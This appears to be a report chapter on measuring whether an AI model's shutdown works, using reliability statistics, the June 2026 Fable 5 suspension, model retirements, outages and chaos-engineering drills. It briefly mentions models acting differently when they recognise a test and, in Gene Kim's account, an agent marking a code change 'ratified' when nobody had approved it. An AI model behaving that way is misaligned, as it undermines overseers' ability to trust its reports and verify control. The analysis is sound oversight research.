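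Salako and Zhao (2022) explain in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* that "95 percent" means that if the true failure probability were above the limit, the system would have at most a 5 percent chance of passing every test. It does not mean that the failure probability has a 95 percent chance of being below the limit. That chance also depends on how likely the various values of p were before testing.

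### Starting from a prior belief

Bayesian statistics takes such a starting belief, called the prior, and updates it with the test results. If the developer considers every value of p equally likely at the start, the prior has the same effect as one extra pass, so the answer barely changes. A prior based on real evidence changes it more. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) mentions successful operation elsewhere, detailed analysis of parts of the code and the quality of the development process as possible grounds for such a prior.

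Suppose such evidence makes the developer 90 percent sure that its stop fails at most 1 percent of the time, and the developer wants to claim with 95 percent confidence that it fails at most 5 percent of the time. Many priors for the failure probability p fit the 90 percent belief. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, introduced a cautious way to choose among them, now called conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor uses the prior that gives the claim the least support. Here, that prior puts 90 percent on a failure probability of exactly 1 percent and the other 10 percent on a value just above 5 percent.

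After 12 passes, the calculation is:

- Failure probability of 1 percent: 0.9 × 0.99^12 = 0.798
- Failure probability just above 5 percent: 0.1 × 0.95^12 = 0.054
- Confidence in the claim: 0.798 / (0.798 + 0.054) = 94 percent

The developer reaches 95 percent after 19 passes, compared with 59 under the simple bound. But an overseer who started out 10 percent sure would need 125 passes, and would be only 15 percent confident after 12. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, found the same pattern for self-driving cars. Under the simple bound, showing that a car is as safe as a human driver takes 275 million miles without a fatality. It takes 69 million for an assessor who is already 90 percent sure that the car is a hundred times safer than a human driver, and 476 million for one who is 10 percent sure.

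The developer's 94 percent confidence starts from a prior of 90 percent, and the tests add only four points. The overseer should therefore spend more time on the grounds for the prior than on the log of passes. More passes also can't support a claim much stricter than the one the prior covers. Under this method, someone whose only prior belief concerns a 1 percent failure rate can never gain confidence in a stricter rate, such as 0.1 percent, however many drills the stop passes.

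### Twenty regions, one control plane

Both calculations treat the tests as independent. Suppose a developer disables a model in all twenty of its regions on the same night, and it stops in every region. Counted as twenty tests, this gives an upper limit of 14 percent on the failure rate. But because the regions share a control plane, all twenty shutdowns may succeed or fail together. In that case the developer has in effect run one test, and the limit is 95 percent. The correct limit is usually somewhere in between, since some faults affect only one region.

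The results of drills on different days can also have a common cause, such as test accounts that were never properly connected to model X. Salako and Zhao model this with a second number, the chance that a failure is followed by another failure. In the extreme case, every test gives the same result as the one before it. A system that fails slightly more often than once in 10,000 attempts then has about a 99.99 percent chance of passing every test, whether there are ten or ten million.

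A stranger result comes from Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*: even a small doubt about independence can make confidence rise at first and then fall as the passes accumulate. A simplified version for model X shows why. Suppose the developer starts with these beliefs:

- 90 percent that the stop is good and fails 1 percent of the time
- 5 percent that it is poor and fails 5 percent of the time
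- 5 percent that it would often fail in an emergency, but that the drill is faulty and always reports a pass

| Passes in a row | Confidence that the stop is good |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 25 | 92% |
| 52 | 91% |
| 200 | 71% |
| 500 | 11% |

Even a good stop should have failed about twice in 200 drills and five times in 500. As the perfect record gets longer, it becomes more likely that the drill cannot detect a failure, so confidence in the stop declines. This decline depends on the assumption that even a good stop sometimes fails. If we instead began 90 percent confident that the stop had no faults at all, confidence would rise and level off at about 95 percent.

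The developer can check whether the drill would detect a failed stop by breaking the stop on purpose. For example, it could withhold the stop command from one region, without telling the people who run the test accounts, and see whether they report a failure.

As with the paired shutdown valves, the failure rates of two separately built stop mechanisms can be multiplied only if the mechanisms fail independently. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* shows how hard it is to establish that independence by testing. It considers separately written programs that each fail about once in 100,000 hours. If the failures were independent, two programs would fail together about once in ten billion hours. If they actually failed together once in ten million hours, a hundred years of testing would most likely not reveal it.

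There is good reason to expect such joint failures. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more joint failures than independence would predict. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) discusses one explanation, which is that some inputs are difficult for everyone's program. For a stop, the difficult input might be an overloaded network, which could delay both mechanisms at once.

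### Changes that make old passes obsolete

The bound also requires p to stay the same throughout the tests. Suppose the developer runs a drill every month for a year and adds a new cloud partner after the ninth. The 12 passes seem to give a limit of 22 percent, but only the last three tested the current service, and three passes give a limit of 63 percent. The first nine are still evidence about the unchanged parts, provided the new partner does not affect them.

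Repairs cause the same difficulty. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a bad repair can make a program worse by any amount, and that the only apparent way to regain confidence is to run the repaired version for a long time without failure. A developer that fails a drill, fixes the fault and passes the next drill should therefore count that pass as the first.

*Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) recommends that a reliability claim identify the version of the service it covers and the changes that call for a new assessment. It lists the model's weights, system prompts (standing instructions to the model), filters, caching and routing among the parts of a version. For a stop, the permissions system, the software that distributes commands and the set of cloud partners would matter more than the weights. If the developer changes one of these every two weeks,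 it would need more than four drills a day to collect 59 passes between changes, which is realistic only for a small, automated test.

### A quiet Wednesday and a real emergency

Reliability engineers try to test each kind of input as often as it occurs in real use, a distribution called the operational profile. Nobody has an operational profile for AI emergencies. The 5.6 percent limit from the Wednesday drills applies to stops made on a quiet morning by an engineer who expects the drill. In an emergency, the network may be overloaded, nobody may be awake to approve the stop, or an attacker may control the account that sends the command.

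Littlewood and Strigini note that the reliability of software varies greatly from one user to another and that, when they wrote, there was no way to calculate its reliability in one environment from tests in another. A developer can at least count the drills run under each kind of condition separately. If 10 of 60 passed drills took place at night without notice, the 95 percent upper limit on the failure rate is about 5 percent for all 60 drills but 26 percent for unannounced night stops.

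Models can also behave differently when they recognize a test, so an agent that stops promptly in a drill may not do so in real use.

### Why testing cannot show very high reliability

Some aircraft systems must have less than a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per hour. Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test software against a similar target, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure in a ten-hour flight. On average, the first failure would take more than a million years to appear with one copy of the software running, and 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

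Littlewood and Strigini reach the same conclusion using Bayesian reasoning. If software has run for some time without failing, an observer with no prior belief should give it a 50 percent chance of running that long again before it fails. That observer must therefore watch the software run for a billion hours without failure before saying that it will probably run for another billion.

Finding and fixing faults improves reliability less and less over time, because the faults that cause frequent failures show up first. In one command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini examined, total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th and the 130th failure, while the average time between failures grew less than fourfold. A development method's good record also gives only limited confidence. If all n earlier products from the same method met their targets, an observer with no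 other knowledge should assign a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2) that the next one will too, which is 92 percent after 11 successes.

An AI stop doesn't need a failure rate as low as one in a billion, and the number of tests needed for its automated parts is manageable. About 3,000 independent passes without a failure would show, with 95 percent confidence, that the failure rate is below 0.1 percent. A script that disables one test account and checks for a refusal could run that many times in a few days, but its passes would cover only that command and that account. Even a much weaker limit is hard to establish for a stop of the whole service. If a developer stopped everything once a year for 12 years, changed nothing in between, and had no failures, it could conclude with the same confidence only that the stop fails less than 22 percent of the time.

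One response is to avoid numerical targets. *DO-178B*, the guidance for aircraft software, sets none for the probability of software errors because its committee did not trust the available methods of estimating it. Littlewood and Strigini object that this amounts to requiring a very low failure probability and then certifying the software by a method that cannot establish it. The industrial safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing, according to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, although it concedes that testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, but probably not in every case.

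Another response is to design the system so that the same tests justify more confidence. *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* explains how pairing a complex mechanism with one so simple that it may have no faults can reduce the reliability calculation to basic arithmetic. For model X, the main stop might be a command through the control plane, and the backup might be a rule that each server's permission to run the model expires after an hour unless somebody renews it. If the main stop fails 5 percent of the time, and there is a 10 percent chance that the backup contains any fault, both would fail together at most 0.5 percent of the time.

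Multiplying is safer here than it would be with two failure rates, because a backup without faults works even under conditions that defeat the main stop. However, the 10 percent is a judgment about the backup's design, so it needs support from code review or mathematical proof. Confidence in both mechanisms may also rest on the same mistaken assumption, such as that no server keeps a spare permission.

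Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, reviewed the debate and kept their main conclusion. They said they had not set a fixed limit on what testing could show, and that the limit depends on the system and the evidence available. Cheaper computers had made very long simulated tests possible, but the doubt had shifted to whether the simulation was realistic and whether the test could recognize a wrong answer. Conservative Bayesian methods don't remove these doubts, but they require an assessor to state them as numbers that others can dispute.

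### How long each part takes to stop

Recording only a pass or a fail discards most of what a stop test can show. Suppose customers send requests to model X at ten addresses, called endpoints. After a stop command, nine of them take 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 3, 4 and 9 minutes to stop producing output. The tenth, in a cloud partner's region working through a queue of overnight jobs, takes 6 hours and 35 minutes.

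The median time is two minutes, so a developer could truthfully say that a typical endpoint stops in two minutes. The average is 42 minutes, almost entirely because of the tenth endpoint. A claim about how long everything takes to stop depends only on the slowest time.

The slow endpoint can matter even if few customers use it. Suppose it handles 2 percent of the traffic, the other nine share the rest equally, and each endpoint answers requests at its usual rate until it stops. The slow endpoint would then answer about three-quarters of the requests that model X answered after the command. A developer should therefore report how much work the model did after the command, as well as the stopping times.

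Recorded times can also give warning of a failure. If the limit is ten minutes and the slowest endpoint takes four minutes in January, six in March and nine in May, every drill through May passes, but the June drill may well fail.

The reasoning behind the zero-failure bound also applies to how long stops take. If a developer runs 59 independent drills and the slowest takes 20 minutes, it can claim with 95 percent confidence that at least 95 percent of stops under the same conditions would finish within 20 minutes. With 12 drills, it could claim this for only 78 percent of stops.

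All of this requires the drill to last long enough. Model X's Wednesday drill ends after ten minutes, so it could not have measured the tenth endpoint's time. The developer should record any endpoint still answering when the drill ends as "more than ten minutes". If the developer left such endpoints out, shortening the drill would make the service appear to stop faster.

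## Full live stops: the Fable 5 suspension of June 2026, model retirements and outages

Developers have little reason to switch off a popular model for every customer just to test whether they can, so most evidence about full live stops comes from stops made for other reasons. The best documented is the June 2026 suspension of two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5.

Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. They share an underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went on general sale, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity work. On June 12 the US government issued an export control directive that, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), suspended access by any foreign national, inside or outside the United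 States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The government had learned that Amazon researchers could get past Fable 5's safeguards and have it find software vulnerabilities. Anthropic disputed that this was serious, but complied. According to *Fable’s Return and Fallout*, a newsletter article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, this was the first time government intervention had led to the suspension of general access to a model.

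The order did not cover US citizens, but they lost access too. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), this was because the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. The order also covered foreign nationals living in the United States, so blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, and only a stop that included US citizens was sure to satisfy it.

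### The evening of June 12

Anthropic received the directive at 5:21 pm Eastern time on a Friday. At 8:50 pm it announced on its status page, its public page for reporting faults, that it had suspended access to both models. IsDown, a website that collects status pages, has a copy of the notice, *We’ve suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026).

Eleven minutes later, some customers still had access. The software developer Simon Willison (2026), in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, a blog post named after Anthropic's statement, reported that at 9:01 pm he could still use Fable 5 in Anthropic's chat service and its coding tool. He then ran a script that sent "hi" to the model through Anthropic's developer interface about once a minute. The 36th request got a reply at 9:57:59 pm, and the 37th failed at 9:59:00 pm.

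The error message for that failure recommended another model, Opus 4.8, and linked to Anthropic's statement. A random fault is unlikely to have produced such a message, so the log almost certainly records a deliberate withdrawal and gives its time to within about a minute.

Meanwhile, Amazon Web Services (AWS), which resells Claude models through Bedrock, had posted its own notice. IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026) includes a copy, timed at 9:26 pm, in which AWS said Anthropic had asked it to revoke access "for all users in all regions".

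| Eastern time | Event | Time since the directive |
|---|---|---|
| 5:21 pm | Anthropic receives the directive | – |
| 8:50 pm | Anthropic's status page announces the suspension | 3 h 29 min |
| 9:01 pm | Willison still has access | 3 h 40 min |
| 9:26 pm | AWS announces Anthropic's request to revoke access | 4 h 5 min |
| 9:57 pm | Willison's last successful request | 4 h 36 min |
| 9:59 pm | Willison's first refusal | 4 h 38 min |

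### What the delay measures

The 4 hours and 38 minutes include everything from reading the letter to changing the system. Anthropic's staff had to work out what the order required, find that they could not sort customers by nationality, decide to cut everyone off, and contact the cloud partners. Only the last few steps belong to the stop mechanism, and neither of Anthropic's two statements gives the time of the command.

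The decision was public by 8:50 pm, so at least 69 minutes passed before it took effect for Willison's account. That interval does not show how long the stop mechanism itself took. Engineers may have sent the command at 8:50 and waited while it spread from server to server. They may equally have spent an hour preparing the error message, sent the command at 9:58 and seen it work almost at once. For anyone worried about harm from the model, the total time from order to effect matters more than either part, because the model keeps answering during legal review too.

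The stop can't be called a pass or a fail, because Anthropic had not published a time limit for one. The government wanted access to end immediately, and by that standard any delay is a failure. But less than five hours seems quick for an unexpected order on a Friday evening.

In its 8:50 pm notice, Anthropic described the suspension as already done, but at least one customer could still use the model. An overseer who accepted the notice as confirmation would have recorded the stop more than an hour too early.

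### Other companies' records

Willison's log is one account sending one kind of request. Other companies' notices extend the evidence, though mostly without times.

GitHub offers Claude models in Copilot, its programming assistant. On June 12, GitHub (2026) reported that it had suspended Fable 5 across all versions of Copilot and that all other Claude models remained available. Three days earlier, it had listed ten places where customers could select Fable 5, from code editors to a phone app, so a full check of the suspension on GitHub alone would need ten probes.

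The evidence that Google and Microsoft withdrew the model from their clouds is indirect. In *Claude Fable 5*, Gerstenhaber (2026) announced on June 9 that the model was available on Google Cloud. On June 30, Anthropic promised to re-enable access on AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry "as quickly as possible", which implies that all three had withdrawn it. The promise doesn't show when they did so or whether every region stopped at the same time. AWS's notice includes a time, but it records a request from Anthropic, not when access ended, and a customer in one of AWS's regions might have kept access for minutes or hours afterward.

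Companies further down the chain found out when their software broke. GitLab's *Duo* (2026) records that all users who tried to use Fable 5 in its agent chat on GitLab.com received errors. GitLab's engineers then removed the model from its services, and users had to choose another one by hand. This supports the claim that the model had stopped on Anthropic's side, because the errors affected users across a whole company's customer base, whereas Willison's log covers one person. It also shows that an application can keep offering a model, and sending requests for it, after the model has become unavailable.

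Netlify, which hosts websites and passes customers' requests on to AI models, posted a notice at 4:25 am on June 13, more than six hours after Willison lost access. According to Pingoru's *AI Gateway* (2026), another copy of a status page, Netlify marked the incident "resolved" on June 15, but the model stayed unavailable for another two weeks. "Resolved" probably meant only that Netlify had closed its notice, so anyone using this status page to measure how long the stop lasted would have got the wrong answer.

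A stop also has to last. AI Pulse's *Claude Fable 5 Status* shows an outside monitor that tested access to the model every five minutes during the suspension, through Anthropic's interface and through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models. It reported the model as still suspended. Such a monitor provides useful evidence about those two routes, and its checks are frequent enough to catch most accidental returns of access.

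Together, these records make it likely that a developer can withdraw a frontier model from several clouds within hours, though outside observers confirmed only part of that. Neither Anthropic nor its partners seem to have published a check that every endpoint had stopped, including slow ones such as overnight job queues. A customer who kept access by mistake would have had little reason to report it.

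The suspension also stopped only part of the service, and Anthropic's accounts, billing and other models kept running. On June 29, during the suspension, Microsoft made Claude in Foundry generally available to its business customers, as Virtualization Review's *As Mythos & Fable Flounder from Feds, Claude Flies on Foundry* (2026) reported. Those customers reach Claude through their existing Azure accounts, so a probe from an Anthropic account does not test their access.

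Anthropic must also have kept the weights, since it later restored both models. During the suspension, it trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests to the model, and measured how often the classifier blocked the technique from the Amazon report. US government researchers also tested the old and new safeguards. Some of this work probably required running Fable 5, so the June 12 suspension cut off customers' access to the model but did not necessarily stop it from running everywhere.

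### A session cut off in the middle

Gene Kim, who writes about software operations, gave the fullest account of how the suspension affected work in progress, in a talk retold by the technology publisher O'Reilly. Kim had built a personal archive run by several long-lived AI agents, each with its own name and job. He was cooking dinner that evening when he learned from his phone that Fable 5 was no longer available.

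Two of Kim's agents switched to Opus 4.8 mid-conversation. Kim shut down twelve timers on two of the agents, along with a list of scheduled jobs, but another scheduled job still ran at 3 a.m. One agent labelled its log entries "Fable" all day although it was running on Opus. An agent added a change to the main copy of the code and marked it "ratified" although nobody had ratified it. A dashboard showed green throughout.

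The withdrawal of Fable 5 worked as intended, but Kim's agents carried on with another model. Kim's account is consistent with a claim that Fable 5 would stop answering, but it would refute a claim that work begun by Fable 5 would stop.

Opus 4.8 was not an equivalent substitute either. The help message for Kim's main tool was out of date and left out a command. Fable 5 would notice that the command existed, look in the source code and run it, but Opus 4.8 read the message and gave up. Software that switches to another model after a stop may therefore leave a task half done that the first model would have finished.

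An investigator who searched the software's logs for "Fable" would have wrongly concluded that the model ran for many hours after the stop, because they recorded the name of a role, not the model filling it. In a stop test, evidence of which model did the work has to come from the company that served it.

Kim's account is one person's recollection of a personal project, told as an entertaining talk. He does not describe what happened to replies that were half written at the moment of withdrawal. But similar failures seem likely in any company that runs agents on a schedule, and few companies would publish them so frankly.

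### How access returned

Access came back in stages. On June 26 the government approved Mythos 5 for a set of US organizations. On June 30 it lifted the controls on both models, and on July 1 Anthropic restored Fable 5 to users worldwide on its own developer platform, chat service, and coding and office tools. Customers of AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry regained access soon afterwards, according to *Fable’s Return and Fallout*.

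Anthropic could restore Mythos 5 to selected organizations first because it had released the model only to chosen partners and knew who they were. It could not have restored Fable 5 selectively by users' nationality. How precisely a developer can stop a model depends on what it already knows about its customers, and it cannot collect that information on the day of an emergency.

The gap between Anthropic's products and the clouds suggests that each cloud needs its own steps to switch a model on, and probably to switch it off. The suspension was also consistent with HSE's advice that a trip should not reset itself, since it ended only when the government and Anthropic agreed that it should.

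The service also changed when it came back. Requests to Fable 5 that the new classifier blocks now go to Opus 4.8, and Anthropic accepted that the classifier would block more harmless coding requests. Some users complained that the model had got worse. In a future stop, another model may answer a request addressed to Fable 5, so a tester has to check which model replied.

### Scheduled retirements

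AI companies regularly retire old versions of their models, and each retirement is a full live stop of one version on a date announced in advance. On July 31, GitHub (2026) announced that six models would leave Copilot on September 1 and suggested a replacement for each. Claude Marketplaces, a third-party digest, reported that Anthropic would retire Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 at 9 am Pacific time on June 15, after which requests to them would return errors instead of switching automatically to a newer model.

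An exact retirement time lets outsiders repeat Willison's measurement without relying on luck. Anyone with an account could start sending requests at 8:50 on the morning of a retirement and record when the first one is refused. The developer could add other checks with little extra effort, because it is stopping the model anyway. It could start a long reply just before the deadline, leave a job in an overnight queue, or ask each cloud partner for the time of its last completed request.

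A retirement also differs from an emergency in other ways. The decision is weeks old, the engineers are at work, and most customers have moved to the replacement, so little traffic remains. The date can slip too. In March, GitHub (2026) announced that Sonnet 4 would leave Copilot on May 1, and on May 1 it changed the date to May 6. A five-day delay hardly matters for an old model but would be a serious failure in an emergency.

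Retirements also do not always apply to every customer. GitHub exempted one of its six models, Sonnet 4.6, from retirement for individual subscribers on annual plans. Resellers and developers may also retire the same model on different dates. Sonnet 4 was due to leave Copilot 40 days before Anthropic's own deadline. Anyone counting a retirement as a passed stop test needs to know which customers and companies it covered.

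There are also too few retirements for repetition to prove much. GitHub's two notices cover seven models, but the six September withdrawals may well go through a single configuration change. In that case there are only two independent tests, and even if outsiders had confirmed both, the 95 percent upper confidence limit on the failure probability would be 78 percent.

Developers also cannot tell from published retirement dates how soon they may have to act. Google Cloud lists the retirement date of Fable 5 as no sooner than June 8, 2027, but the suspension came almost a year before that.

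### Outages

An unplanned outage at an AI company can show how customers cope without a service, but not whether a deliberate shutdown would work. Such outages are common. IsDown lists 50 incidents at Anthropic in the 30 days to June 16, most of them errors on a single model. The same list includes the suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which IsDown graded "minor".

Outages are the best evidence of what customers do when a service becomes unavailable. On June 17, most of the leading models in Copilot were unavailable in all regions for about 70 minutes, according to GitHub's *Incident with Copilot Availability* (2026). Customers could switch to one of the remaining models, as GitLab's users had done a few days earlier. They have fewer alternatives when several models fail together. The Next Web's *Claude’s latest wobble lands in a worse week* (2026) reported errors across several Claude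 models on June 23, affecting the chat service, the developer interface and the coding tool while Fable 5 was still suspended. Stopping all of a developer's models would resemble June 23 more than June 12.

Most outages are also partial. On July 16, Fable 5 in Copilot had errors for four and a half hours, but GitHub's *Claude Fable 5 experiencing degraded performance* (2026) reports an average error rate of 1.4 percent and a peak of about 31 percent.

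In a stop test, one failed request could be an ordinary error. At the peak error rate, five failures in a row would happen by chance about 0.3 percent of the time if errors were independent. But errors often come in bursts, so a test should also record the error message and continue for some time. Willison's log recorded only one failure, which is convincing because of its error message.

Some outages come closer to a test of the stop command. GitHub traced the June 17 incident to a configuration change that its system treated as invalid, and ended it by reversing the change. According to Pulsetic's *Elevated errors across Fable 5* (2026), a mistaken demand for usage credits kept users from selecting Fable 5 in Anthropic's own products for 71 minutes on July 17. In both cases a faulty setting withdrew models from many users, so the channel a developer would use to send a deliberate stop does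 reach them. Neither incident shows that the intended command is correct or that it would end sessions already open.

Outages do point to a risk that on-call engineers could undo a deliberate stop. They treat a vanished model as a fault and try to restore it, which took about an hour at GitHub. If the cause had been a deliberate stop that nobody had told them about, they might have undone it just as quickly. A stop drill should therefore include the staff who repair outages, to check that they can tell a deliberate stop from a fault.

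A stop can cause an outage. At 10:03 pm on June 12, four minutes after Willison's cut-off, Anthropic began investigating errors on Opus 4.8, the model that its error message recommended. IsDown's *Elevated errors on Claude Opus 4.8* (2026) records that the incident lasted about ten minutes but gives no cause. Customers moving over from Fable 5 may have overloaded the model. The timing could also be a coincidence, since IsDown lists six other incidents on Opus 4.8 in the previous two weeks. A developer could use its traffic records to find out whether a stop had caused such an overload. A partial drill would probably not show this problem, because it moves too few customers.

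### Crediting a real stop as a test

Process plants sometimes count a real trip as a proof test. If the flame goes out and the shutdown valve closes, the trip has worked under real conditions, and the plant may be able to postpone the next scheduled test. Engineers usually allow this only if the records show what each component did and whether it did so within its time limit. They credit only the parts that the trip used, so a trip that an operator starts with the stop button does not count as a test of the flame detector.

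Two valves in the same pipe are harder to test. If one closes and the other sticks open, the gas still stops, and the flow meter reads the same as if both had closed. Unless someone records each valve's position, the plant may count the broken valve as having passed.

A letter started the June 12 stop, so the stop does not show whether Anthropic's monitoring would have noticed a dangerous model. It does show that people with the authority to stop the model were available on a Friday evening, without notice, and used that authority, which no scheduled drill can show. But the government had already decided that access must end. A company that has to reach that conclusion on its own, with revenue at stake and uncertain evidence, may take much longer.

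Anthropic's interface earns partial credit, and the problem of the two valves applies to it. From outside, a refusal at the interface looks the same whether one barrier is working or three. The inference servers may have finished their queues and unloaded the model, or they may have been ready to answer any request that got past the interface. Cached permissions can also let a request through after the stop, which is another reason to check the systems behind the interface.

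The cloud providers' records show that the partners received the request and acted on it at some point, but they contain too little detail to justify further credit. Customers' applications and agents get no credit, because GitLab and Kim both had to repair or stop their own systems.

At best, the suspension counts as one successful stop of part of the deployment, and one success is almost no evidence about the failure rate. It is still useful because it happened under conditions that no planned test reproduces. Hundreds of millions of people had access, nobody had prepared, and the partners were other companies with their own staff.

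Anthropic could still earn more credit from the suspension by publishing its records of when engineers sent each command, when the last request on every endpoint finished and how many requests the model answered in between. Its cloud partners hold equivalent records for their regions. With Anthropic's times published, outsiders could check at least the entry for Willison's account against his log. That credit would soon lose value, though, because Fable 5 returned with a new classifier and new routing to Opus 4.8, so the June records describe a service that has since changed.

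## Partial drills and canary regions in live service

A developer that wants evidence before an emergency has to stop its own model on purpose. If the test is short and announced, the developer loses little revenue, but these measures reduce the harm to users much less and barely reduce the risk that the service restarts badly.

### What a full test would cost

Companies often quote a run rate, which is their recent revenue scaled up to a full year. If model X has a run rate of $10 billion, dividing by the 8,760 hours in a year gives a cost of at most about $1.1 million for an hour without it at average traffic, or $190,000 for ten minutes. The real loss is usually smaller because subscribers still pay for the month, and some other customers, such as those with documents to summarize, can send their work after the test. If subscriptions bring in 40 percent of the revenue and half of the other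 work comes back later, the hour costs about $340,000. This estimate leaves out the loss from customers who move to a competitor, which is hard to measure.

Contracts also make a live test harder to run. A promise of 99.9 percent availability over a 30-day month allows 43 minutes of downtime, so a ten-minute test fits unless ordinary faults have already used up most of the allowance. Many contracts also exclude maintenance that the supplier announces in advance. Getting agreement is harder, because each cloud partner has made promises to its own customers, and every partner would have to accept the test and the same ten minutes.

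Users who depend on the model have the strongest objection to live drills. In ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, Gary Barlet of the security firm Illumio warns that workflows could fail overnight if a model suddenly became unavailable. Darren Guccione of Keeper Security expects smaller companies to be more exposed because they are more likely to depend on the same few models. With notice, a company can work around a test or use it to rehearse its own backup. But an agent four hours into a task may lose all that work even if the stop lasts one minute, so shortening the test doesn't reduce that harm.

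Restarting can take longer than the test. Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), a notice from a company whose web checkout relies on Google's cloud, reproduces Google's report on an outage that June. After engineers disabled the faulty code, servers in one of Google's largest regions restarted together and overloaded a database they shared. That region took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes to recover. A planned ten-minute stop of a whole AI service could overrun in the same way, and practicing on smaller stops is the safe way to find out.

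### Four ways to stop part of a service

Engineers can stop the model in one data-center region. They may first drain the region by sending its traffic elsewhere until its servers are idle. Draining protects users, but the drill then mostly tests the routing system, because the servers have no requests to refuse. Nobody would wait for the drain in an emergency, so a realistic regional drill cuts off the servers while they are busy.

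The developer can instead cut off a group of users, perhaps its own staff first, then volunteers, then a random one percent of accounts. Those accounts lose access to the model in every region and every cloud at once, which a regional drill cannot achieve. But the servers keep running the model for everyone else, so the drill doesn't show that they would shut it down.

When choosing customers for a partial drill, a developer will be most reluctant to cut off a hospital or a government agency, but such customers are also the most likely to have dedicated servers or special permissions that a stop command might miss. *Weathering the Unexpected*, a Google article about the company's own failure drills, describes a sensible rule for exemptions. A team that knows its service could not survive a test may skip it, but Google then counts the service as having failed, and no team can claim a pass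 in advance. A developer that exempts a hospital should likewise record the hospital's access as an untested route.

A version drill withdraws one version of the model everywhere, as a retirement does, but without weeks of notice. It ends with "no service anywhere" for that version, and it involves the real cloud partners. However, the servers that ran the withdrawn version probably switch straight to running another.

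Finally, the developer can build a duplicate of the service, send it artificial traffic and stop all of it. Engineers can safely create conditions there that they would never impose on real customers, such as an overloaded control plane. *Weathering the Unexpected* cautions that the settings of test environments sometimes differ significantly from those of the live service, which makes the results less realistic. A duplicate also has no real cloud partners or customers unless they agree to take part.

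### What Google, Netflix and Amazon do

Large internet companies have been deliberately breaking their own live services for years. They do this to make sure the service survives, whereas a stop test checks that it can be stopped, but their findings about people and tools apply to both.

Google's Disaster Recovery Testing program (DiRT) began in 2006, according to the O'Reilly book chapter *Google DiRT*. *Weathering the Unexpected* describes an annual exercise in which hundreds of engineers and operations staff spend several days breaking live systems while the organizers keep key experts and managers from helping. The exercises have caused accidental outages and sometimes cost Google revenue.

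In one drill, organizers simulated an earthquake near Google's headquarters in Mountain View, California. They took down a data center that ran internal systems and disconnected the headquarters campus. Some teams had planned to move their services onto their office computers, which nobody could reach. The loss of the data center also disrupted the login system and locked most teams out of their workstations. Offices elsewhere had to take over the emergency alerts, but the setting that redirected them depended on a system that was down.

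In another Google exercise, a system for approving internal requests moved to another site successfully, but everyone who could give critical approvals was in Mountain View, and only they could change the list of approvers. If stopping a model needs a vice president's approval, a drill should make that vice president unreachable. Google also had a written emergency communications plan, but in the first exercise only one person found it and joined the right conference call. In the next exercise, more than 100 people found it, and the organizers learned that the call could hold only 40.

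Real disasters still exposed problems that the drills had missed. After Hurricane Sandy in 2012, Krishnan, who led the program, told Network Computing that the storm had revealed many gaps and that some of the solutions Google had chosen were contrived.

Google limits harm to users during tests by taking down only capacity it does not need at the time. If engineers cannot find the fix quickly, they end the test before Google needs that capacity again (Treynor, 2020, *Building resilient systems to weather the unexpected*). A stop drill under this rule would run only when traffic was low, leaving the stop untested at peak hours.

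Netflix practices evacuating an entire region. Its family of tools, as the IEEE Computer Society describes it, includes Chaos Monkey, which kills single servers, Chaos Gorilla, which simulates the loss of an availability zone (a separate site within a region), and Chaos Kong, which simulates the loss of a whole region. Ramanujam (2018), in *How Netflix does failovers in 7 minutes flat*, describes how an evacuation originally worked:

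1. Engineers notice that fewer people in one region are managing to start a show than at the same time a day or a week earlier.
2. They add servers in the other two regions.
3. They forward a growing share of the troubled region's traffic to those servers.
4. They change the internet's address records so that viewers' devices contact the other regions directly. Devices that still hold the old address reach the troubled region, which passes them on.

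Evacuating a region at Netflix used to take about 45 minutes, including about 35 spent waiting for extra servers to be ready. Netflix then kept a pool of servers on standby, which cut the time to seven minutes. According to the talk summary on O'Reilly's conference site, an evacuation used to need everyone, including vice presidents, and now usually ends with a short "all is well" email.

A developer might also get faster at stopping its model by practicing. But deciding to stop would still be harder than it is for Netflix. Netflix can evacuate a region on suspicion because viewers hardly notice, while an engineer who stops model X by mistake cuts off paying customers. Netflix also had only enough spare capacity to evacuate one region at a time, so this procedure didn't help when several regions were in trouble.

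Amazon calls its exercises game days. jmason.ie's *Weathering the Unexpected* (2012), a short blog note on Google's article, describes Google's program as clearly based on them. InfoQ's *Chaos Engineering*, an article by Netflix engineers, lists Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Facebook among the companies with similar techniques. Amazon's findings seem to be less public than Google's. Smaller companies also run such tests. Dropbox's *That time we unplugged a data center to test our disaster readiness* describes a program that first moved live records from one site to another in 2015, in what was meant to be a one-off exercise.

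### Why stopping a region does not stop the model

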